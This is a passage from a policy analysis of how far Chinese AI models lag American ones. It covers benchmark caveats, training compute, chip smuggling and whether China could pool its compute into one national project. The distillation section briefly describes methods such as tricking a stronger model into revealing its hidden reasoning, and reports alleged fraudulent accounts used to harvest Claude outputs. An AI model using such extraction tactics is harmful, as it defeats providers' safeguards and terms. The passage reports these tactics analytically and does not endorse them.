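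Epoch AI more recently estimated a lag of only four months for January to May 2026, but this is how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. American companies also publish open-weight models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, so this lag can differ from China's. For now the two are close, because nearly all of China's leading models are open. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly higher than Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 when it came out at the end of March 2026, but Zhipu's open GLM-5.1 passed it a week later. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, the open-weight lag would grow even if China kept pace.

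The four-month figure also depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which gives a third answer at the frontier's usual pace:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore support estimates of the lag from four to eight months.

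In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5, and that the gap was widening. CAISI runs its own tests and analyzes the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can compare models that did different tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a steady gap. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so a widening gap would suit the department.

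CAISI's next result was less favourable to that view. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, it placed the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag covers only cyber skills, although Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, presents it as general. It also comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with the record of closed models over time, not directly with any one current model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

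The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this as a general lag, while The Decoder cites it in an article about cyber tests.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average |
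| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American, cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Open-weight and closed | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

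### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Chinese models lag less on public benchmarks than on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, who found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Anyone can study the questions in a public test, and a developer can train for them without intending to.

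CAISI's coding results show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and doesn't publish, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because PortBench is harder. An easy test can't separate models that all score near the maximum. On one public set of science questions, for example, every model CAISI listed scored between 90% and 96%.

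American developers train for benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It also says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models, meaning its strength in coding doesn't extend as far into other work.

Developers' own results need the most caution because the developer chooses the tests. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model in July. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on 12. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cyber benchmark.

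Government testers found a much wider gap when they examined K3's cyber skills in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results:

- Exploiting flaws: The test used 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws.
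- Attacking a simulated company network: K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

A score less than half as high may still mean a lag of only a few months, because cyber skills have improved so quickly.

Some testing choices make Chinese models look worse. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the gap between the versions ordinary users get may be smaller. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt Zhipu recommends, so an evaluator unfamiliar with a model can easily underrate it.

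Release dates probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Interconnects says that Chinese developers tend to publish a model within days of finishing it, while American developers wait months. A Chinese model released six months after an American one could therefore have been finished eight or nine months after it. Epoch AI likewise warns that leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

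The measured gap also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging every generation of models by one fixed set, because each benchmark is a product of its time. Once both sides do well on an old test, the gap seems to disappear. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2, while Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6%, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

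Ahmed reported in late November that the latest Artificial Analysis scores were 65 for the American side and 47 for the Chinese side. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 had scored 60 in August. Since a finished model doesn't get worse, China's lower score in November almost certainly comes from a harder version of the index. The November scores show a large gap, but we can't use them to determine whether it has grown since August.

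### A large compute gap and a short lag

The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at roughly 16-fold. Individual models also differ greatly in the compute used to train them. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which cover each model's own training but not earlier experiments.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
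| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

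Less than seven months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the training compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because it did better than Grok 4 with much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored two points lower than GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for both American models speculative, but only a tenfold or larger error would explain how Kimi K2.5 got similar scores with so much less compute.

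#### Following costs less than leading

The first company to reach a new level of capability has to pay for the experiments that fail. Its competitors can copy what worked, often from published papers or just from seeing that a method is possible. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

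American companies with plenty of chips can also match older models with much less compute, which suggests that following takes less compute in general. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than six months later, with about a seventh of the training compute. OpenAI had no need to train on a competitor's answers, but it may have trained gpt-oss-120b partly on answers from its own larger models, so this example doesn't fully separate the effect of following from that of distillation.

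Since 2023, Chinese models have come close to the frontier without often passing it, which is also what we would expect from a follower. A shortage of compute would produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence that Chinese developers are following.

#### Efficient design

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 used only about a quarter more training compute than DeepSeek-V3 had a year earlier, yet it scored 13 points higher. DeepSeek's models therefore improved nearly as fast as the frontier over that period.

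Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese developers focus on efficiency largely because they lack chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot build mixture-of-experts models and have also changed attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, so that long texts need less computing and memory. Some Chinese models store their parameters at 4 bits, which makes them cheaper to run.

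According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Zhipu saved compute by improving that model through post-training instead of pre-training a new one. Zhipu also says that changes to its system more than doubled the speed of its reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation suggests that efficiency alone isn't enough. Suppose both countries' developers use the same methods, and a Chinese developer with a seventh of the compute matches an American model once those methods have become seven times as efficient. For that to take only seven months, efficiency would have to improve about 28-fold a year:

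7^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 28

The older models in the table suggest a slower rate. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about 21 months. The true rate must be higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, and reasoning training may have raised it further. Still, shared progress would have to be extremely fast to produce the actual lag by itself.

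Chinese designs could also be more efficient than American ones. The best evidence would be an outside team training a comparable model from scratch with the stated methods and compute, without using any other model's answers. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, but this is weaker evidence because a company can charge low prices by accepting low profits.

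#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Many companies do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly do it to American models without permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four methods:

- Synthetic data: The developer asks the stronger model to produce examples, then trains its own model on them.
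- Reasoning: It tricks the stronger model into revealing the steps behind an answer, which American companies usually hide.
- Data cleaning: It uses the stronger model to remove errors from its training data.
- Grading: It uses the stronger model to judge its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. It also says that one network used over 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ahmed reports that Chinese developers reject the accusations of distillation. Anthropic separately accused Moonshot in the summer of 2026, and Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to Exame.

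Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have eight to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's post-training. That is a difference of about one order of magnitude, though CNAS describes it as "orders of magnitude". The volume would still be large for post-training, but even all 400 billion tokens would add only about 1% to the 35 trillion that Meituan used for pre-training.

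CNAS also argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it worked. It cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that distillation happens and helps, but it doesn't show how much it helps.

CNAS acknowledges that it is impractical to test directly how much Chinese models gain from training on American models' answers. This would require training the same Chinese model with and without those answers, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do best at coding and science, where answers may be easiest to copy, but that doesn't settle the question. Companies short of compute would also concentrate on those subjects because customers pay for them.

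If Chinese models stayed close mainly by copying American ones, we would expect them to be further behind in cyber skills than overall. The public versions of American models have safeguards against many requests to exploit software, which should make those skills harder to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor result. But by CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

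Chan thinks distillation can improve models only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Chinese developers also publish original methods that American researchers recognise, which would be unlikely if they were only copying answers. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but the evidence doesn't show that it's the main cause of China's progress.

#### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips narrow the compute gap. Counting rented chips raises China's share of world compute from about 10% to 14% and cuts the American advantage from sevenfold to roughly fivefold. The smuggled and rented chips matter more for training than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

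The number of foreign chips each Chinese company has doesn't explain which one is ahead, though all of them may have needed some. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold the largest stocks, but smaller companies have produced many of China's strongest models. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above Alibaba's best at 150.2. CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

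#### Western compute spent on customers

American companies use much of their compute (about half, in OpenAI's case) to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model. If this explained why Chinese models lag so little, the gap in training compute should be smaller than the gap in total compute.

The compute gap appears to grow, from about sevenfold to 16-fold. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources, but Chinese companies also have to serve users, and have fewer chips left over afterwards. OpenAI's research and training compute alone was nearly seven times Corvino's estimate for training across all of China. This explanation has the least support of the five.

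### Where the shortage shows

A shortage of compute should affect research first. A company with few chips tests fewer ideas before a large training run and can less easily absorb a failed run. Outsiders can't count a company's experiments, but its spending gives some indication. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with Microsoft's $80 billion in 2025 alone. He says Chinese start-ups lack money as well as chips, so export controls don't account for the whole difference.

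eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported in January that Chinese developers were more cautious about overtaking the United States than China's new models might suggest. According to Hindustan Times, they doubted that their models could outclass American ones before 2030, but became more confident after Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June.

Until the autumn, release dates showed little sign of a compute shortage. Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Some of these updates took relatively little compute. GLM-5.3, for example, reused an existing base model. A developer can keep up this pace for a while, but eventually it needs a larger base model and the chips to pre-train it.

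A chip shortage also limits how many people can use a model. A company with too few chips can make users wait, limit how much they use, raise prices or offer a smaller model. DeepSeek, for example, may have little capacity to spare. Tech Buzz China estimates that the smaller V4 Flash handles most of DeepSeek's requests from AI agents, which is consistent with a shortage, though customers may prefer it because it is cheaper.

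The gap is largest in revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips limits how many customers a company can serve, which limits its revenue and leaves it less money to buy chips. But Chinese companies also give away their models' parameters and charge very little. GLM-5.2, for example, cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5. Their revenue would probably be lower than American companies' even if they had enough chips.

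### After the November controls

Several Chinese companies have reported problems that they or others link to the new limits on renting foreign chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said updates to its Hunyuan models would be delayed, according to the Hindustan Times. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Ahmed, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed releases.

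It is too early to blame all of this on the rule. Ahmed's article appeared eight days after BIS issued the rule, and existing data centres still have time to obtain licences. Some landlords may have cut off Chinese customers early, and developers may have changed their plans in advance. But Zhipu and Alibaba were probably short of chips already.

Ahmed also forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, though no one has yet measured a lag of that length since the rule. Nine months would be about three months longer than CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, but only one month longer than its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tveit Ihle had already found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests before the controls, so anyone checking the forecast will have to use the same test before and after.

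Elon Musk's June forecast was more favourable to China. He predicted that a Chinese model would match Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, in early 2027. That would be a lag of roughly seven to nine months. Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long".

The lag could grow for several reasons at once. American developers have cracked down on distillation, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips, which should make smuggling harder. Some investors also worry that Chinese engineers will follow the chips abroad. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the size of the lag alone won't show whether losing chips or losing access to American models did more harm.

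Comparing companies could help separate the effects of losing rented chips from those of losing access to American models' answers. Losing the chips should hurt smaller developers most and mainly delay new base models, while losing the answers should weaken post-training at any company that relied on them, however many chips it has.

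## Could a pooled national effort match a leading Western lab?

China has much less AI compute than the United States, but American compute is spread across many companies. A Chinese project could rival a leading American developer if the state gave it enough of China's chips. At the end of 2025, half of China's compute would have given such a project roughly as much as Anthropic had and somewhat less than OpenAI had. By the end of 2026, half would probably be much less than either company has, because both are adding compute faster than China is. There is also little sign that Beijing wants to pool the country's chips.

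### How much compute does one Western developer have?

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
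| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this power into a number of chips. The method assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, allows a few months for data centres to switch them on, and divides the total power by what each chip and its server draw. Epoch AI gets a similar estimate, 1.64 million H100e, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

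Anthropic's figure is less certain. It starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests it had less than that. But Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at one Amazon campus in Indiana and rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above 1 million is plausible. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

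These numbers are now nearly a year old, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, that much power would run 4.6 million to 5.5 million H100e. Newer chips provide more compute per watt, so Epoch AI expects growth closer to another quadrupling, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e.

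### Half of China's chips

At the start of 2026, China had about 2 million H100e within its borders, or 2.8 million including ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. Half of these totals is 1 million to 1.4 million, or 57% to 80% of what OpenAI had.

The case that a pooled Chinese effort could match a leading Western lab is strongest if the comparison covers only research and training. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100e for building models. A state project with no customers could use all its compute to build models, so at the end of 2025 it would have had more compute for this than OpenAI.

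The table repeats the calculation for the end of 2026, using the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100e for China, about 1 million of them rented. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's compute quadruples and that OpenAI still uses half of it for research and training.

| | End of 2025 (H100e) | End of 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of China's compute, including rented chips | 1.4 million | 2.3 million |
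| Half of the chips inside China | 0.9 to 1 million | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI, all uses | 1.7 million | about 7 million |
| OpenAI, research and training only | 0.9 million | about 3.5 million |

To match OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2026, the project would need about three-quarters of all Chinese compute, equivalent to almost every AI chip inside China. ChinaTalk's newer model implies a larger Chinese total of about 6 million H100e, but half of that is still only 3 million. The result depends heavily on OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI reached only 4.6 million H100e, the half it uses for research would be 2.3 million, again equal to the project's compute.

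Comparing rated speeds also overstates China's computing power relative to the West's. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications suggest 77%. If other Huawei chips fall short by as much, the Huawei part of the pool provides about a fifth less computing power than the table shows.

### One training run

A single training run is a much easier target than a developer's whole research budget. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e. If it ran at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it could do this much arithmetic:

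81,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for finished models and the earlier calculation for Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Horinger run = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.02 |
| LongCat-2.0, pre-training | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.24 |
| Horinger for 100 days | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 |
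| 1 million H100e for 100 days | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 12 |

On paper, even without national pooling, one existing Chinese data centre could train a model with about four times as much compute as GPT-5 and more than half as much as Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

The 40% utilization figure is optimistic for Huawei chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses it for a leading American developer, while Huawei reported 30% for its own Pangu Ultra. At 30%, the Horinger run would use 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still three times as much compute as GPT-5. Reliability at that scale is also unproven, and the campus would have to stop serving its other customers. The largest model reportedly pre-trained on Chinese chips so far, LongCat-2.0, used less than 5% of the compute that Horinger could theoretically provide in 100 days.

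The compute used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Horinger would need five years for a run of that size, while a pool of 1 million H100e would need about five months. The trend may overstate what a leading model requires, because GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with far less compute.

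No known Chinese site comes close to 1 million H100e. The largest in Epoch AI's November data, VNET's at Ulanqab, has about 123,000. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. By that measure, the largest Chinese sites are about two years behind, a much longer lag than Chinese models have.

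Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published before much of Colossus 2 opened, projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. Its forecast of 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026 was nearly right.

### Gathering the chips

Rented chips would be the hardest part of the pool to keep. They are in other countries, and Beijing can't order a Malaysian data centre to hand them over. The US rule of November 2026 also limits what such data centres may offer Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has spare capacity, which suggests that some Chinese customers have already lost access. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* quotes a consultant who thinks middlemen could rent chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan instead. That might keep individual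 companies supplied, but it would be an unreliable basis for a national project.

ChinaTalk's April count put the computing power inside China at about 900,000 H100-equivalents from foreign chips, 700,000 from Huawei chips and 200,000 from other Chinese designers' chips. The foreign chips are mostly Nvidia's and range from H20s to Blackwells. Owners of smuggled chips have reasons to hide them, although a determined government could probably find many of them.

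Mixing makes of chip is a serious problem for a large training run. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, calls compatibility between different chips a major obstacle, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. The article also reports that when the Chinese company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model in November 2026, more than 10 chipmakers had already adapted their chips to run it. But each make of chip ran its own copy of a small model, which is far easier than training one large model across all of them.

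A pool of Huawei chips alone would avoid much of this difficulty because the chips share one software platform. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right, Huawei will have supplied about 1.6 million H100e in total by the end of that year, nearly as much as OpenAI had a year earlier. But the chips span several generations, and almost a quarter of their compute is in 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training.

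Beijing could also build a new cluster from new chips. A million H100e would use nearly 14 months of Huawei's entire output and, at Horinger's efficiency, draw about 2.1 GW of power. China can easily provide the power, but Beijing would have to divert the chips from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and every other customer waiting for them.

Having compute scattered across many sites is less of a handicap than it used to be. China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. Even if they held the whole official total for September 2026, they would average only about 50,000 H100e. A huge pre-training run needs more than that in one place, but developers now spend a much smaller share of their compute on pre-training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training used 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early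 2024 and was on course to use 7% by late 2026, with post-training going from 5% to 55%. Much of post-training consists of generating answers, which can be done at separate sites, as can small experiments. A pooled project could therefore make good use of most of China's centres, even if only a few could take part in its largest run.

A national pool would take chips away from AI services whose use is growing quickly. Global Times reports that China processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. ChinaTalk estimated that serving users needed about 431,000 H100e in early 2026. If that need grew in proportion to the tokens, it would have reached about 1.7 million by June, although better software and smaller models will have kept the true figure lower. A pool that took half of 4.6 million H100e would leave 2.3 million for everyone else. That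 might just cover existing services, but it would leave little for other developers' training and not enough for demand to quadruple again.

Some of this demand would be hard for the government to cut. ChinaTalk attributes about a third of the chips used for inference to recommendation systems, surveillance, and military-related and industrial AI. China's largest internet companies run the recommendation systems day and night, and the state itself wants the surveillance.

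A state project could also benefit from pooling companies' researchers and data. Qian reports that DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data. But the government would have to choose who leads the project, and in 2023 probably nobody would have chosen DeepSeek or Moonshot over Alibaba. Competition between companies has helped China find its best developers, and a single project would lose much of that benefit.

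### Is Beijing trying to do this?

Beijing seems to put wider use of AI ahead of a pooled effort to match a leading Western lab. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, which is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" programme. Robotics and other physical uses of AI are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building AGI, but this does not mean the state will give them the country's chips.

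*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as "managed pluralism", a phrase that fits a state guiding many companies better than one running a single laboratory. The way chips are allocated also fits this description. China's largest technology companies get the best domestic chips first, while DeepSeek's new data centre has to wait for Huawei to make enough of them. A government pooling its compute would probably have chosen one developer and supplied it first.

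China has a concentrated national effort in chipmaking. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project and says Huawei coordinates the foundries and equipment makers. If the state made pooling chips for one AI project a priority, it could use this recent effort as a model. The planned national grid of data centres could also make pooling easier by giving the government more influence over who uses the centres.

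A secret project is possible, but a very large one would be hard to hide. A site with 1 million H100e would need about 12 times Horinger's power for its computers, and enough equipment to cool them. Analysts already find Chinese data centres in satellite images. Secrecy would be easier if the project used many existing sites, since satellite images can't show who is using the chips inside.

### How forecasts of Chinese catch-up have fared

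Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress in which China pools its compute. Dean expected China to keep about 13% of the world's compute through 2027 but to raise the share it devotes to AGI development from 40% to 90%. The Chinese project would then have 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, the equivalent of about 12 million H100s. The leading American company would have 20%, so even with nearly all of China's compute pooled, the project would have about 60% as much as the leader.

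This result depends on China pooling its compute. If it still put only 40% of its compute into AGI development, its share would be about 5%, a quarter of the leader's.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online critique, objects that Dean's section on chip production almost ignores China. The objection is largely fair, since the section models TSMC and SK Hynix, but Dean does allow for growing Chinese production when dividing up the world's compute. Dean forecast 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million. China's share, at 10% to 14%, is also close to Dean's forecast.

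Other parts of the forecast have been less accurate. Dean expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by February 2026. That is eight times the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of, although companies seldom disclose such figures. China hasn't pooled its compute either.

Newer estimates give a similar ratio for the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress expects China to have 8.8 million H100e, or 6 million if it loses all its rented chips. Pooling 90% of that would give 5.4 million to 7.9 million. OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. At its 2025 efficiency, 12 GW would run 11 million H100e, so the Chinese pool would have about half to three-quarters as much compute as OpenAI.

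McGuire's December 2025 scenario depends on American exports. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, Chinese companies would have more new compute that year than China could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000 and could put them in one data centre three times as large as the biggest then operating.

McGuire wrote the scenario to assess a policy, not to predict events, and almost none of it has happened. Washington reportedly capped sales at 75,000 chips per customer, and Beijing then blocked most imports. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but its refusal of the much better H200 makes that less likely. Even the scenario's 750,000-chip data centre would be half the size of Colossus 2 in late November 2026.

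Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, gave a median forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The median is about 800,000 H100e at 8-bit precision. He too expected H200s to dominate, with legally imported H200s making up 60% of the total and Huawei Ascends 25%.

He got the mix of chips badly wrong, but his total may turn out to be reasonable. Most of the H200s he expected didn't arrive, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e, more than four times his forecast for Ascends. Adding perhaps 240,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the difference between two estimates made a year apart, gives about 1.1 million H100e, which is above his median but within his range.

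EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, assumes China's share of world compute will rise from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade, with the United States at 84%. A project with 90% of China's compute would then have about 14% of the world's. It could match the leading American developer if American compute stayed divided among several companies, but not if one of them had the 20% share that Dean forecast for 2027.

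Some forecasters think China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. They assume that China will have working EUV machines by then and that power shortages will slow American construction. Each assumption is plausible, but China probably needs both to take the lead. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, about as much compute as Dean expected one American company to have at the end of 2027.

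| Forecast | What it says about China | Main assumption | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | One project with 12% of world compute by end of 2027 | The state pools 90% of China's compute | World total and China's share close, no pooling |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million H200s in 2026 | Both governments allow the sales | Beijing blocks most imports |
| Grunewald, for 2026 | About 800,000 H100e acquired | H200s supply 60% | Few H200s, many more Ascends |
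| EU 2031, to the end of the decade | Nearly 16% of world compute | Chinese capacity grows slightly faster than the world's | Too early to judge |
| Overtaking after 2030 | More compute than the United States | Chinese EUV and American power shortages | Too early to judge |

### If Western developers slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Whether he is right depends partly on what the companies slow down.

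If OpenAI bought no more compute in 2027, it would stay at about 7 million H100e. Half of China's compute at the end of that year would be 3 million to 4.4 million H100e, so a project with that share would still fall short. To catch up, the project would need about 80% of China's compute, based on the higher total that includes rented chips. A freeze of two or three years would threaten the American lead much more, because Huawei's output should keep growing.

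A pause in training would have a different effect, because American companies could keep buying chips in the meantime. Chinese developers are six to eight months behind, so they might match today's American models during a pause of that length without any pooling. Moving ahead would be harder, because they would no longer have a stronger model to learn from and would have to spend their own compute on failed experiments. A large national pool would help most at that point.

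Qian doubts that China's pool of researchers would let it take advantage of a slowdown, because most Chinese researchers who went to work in the United States have stayed. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

### If AI speeds up AI research

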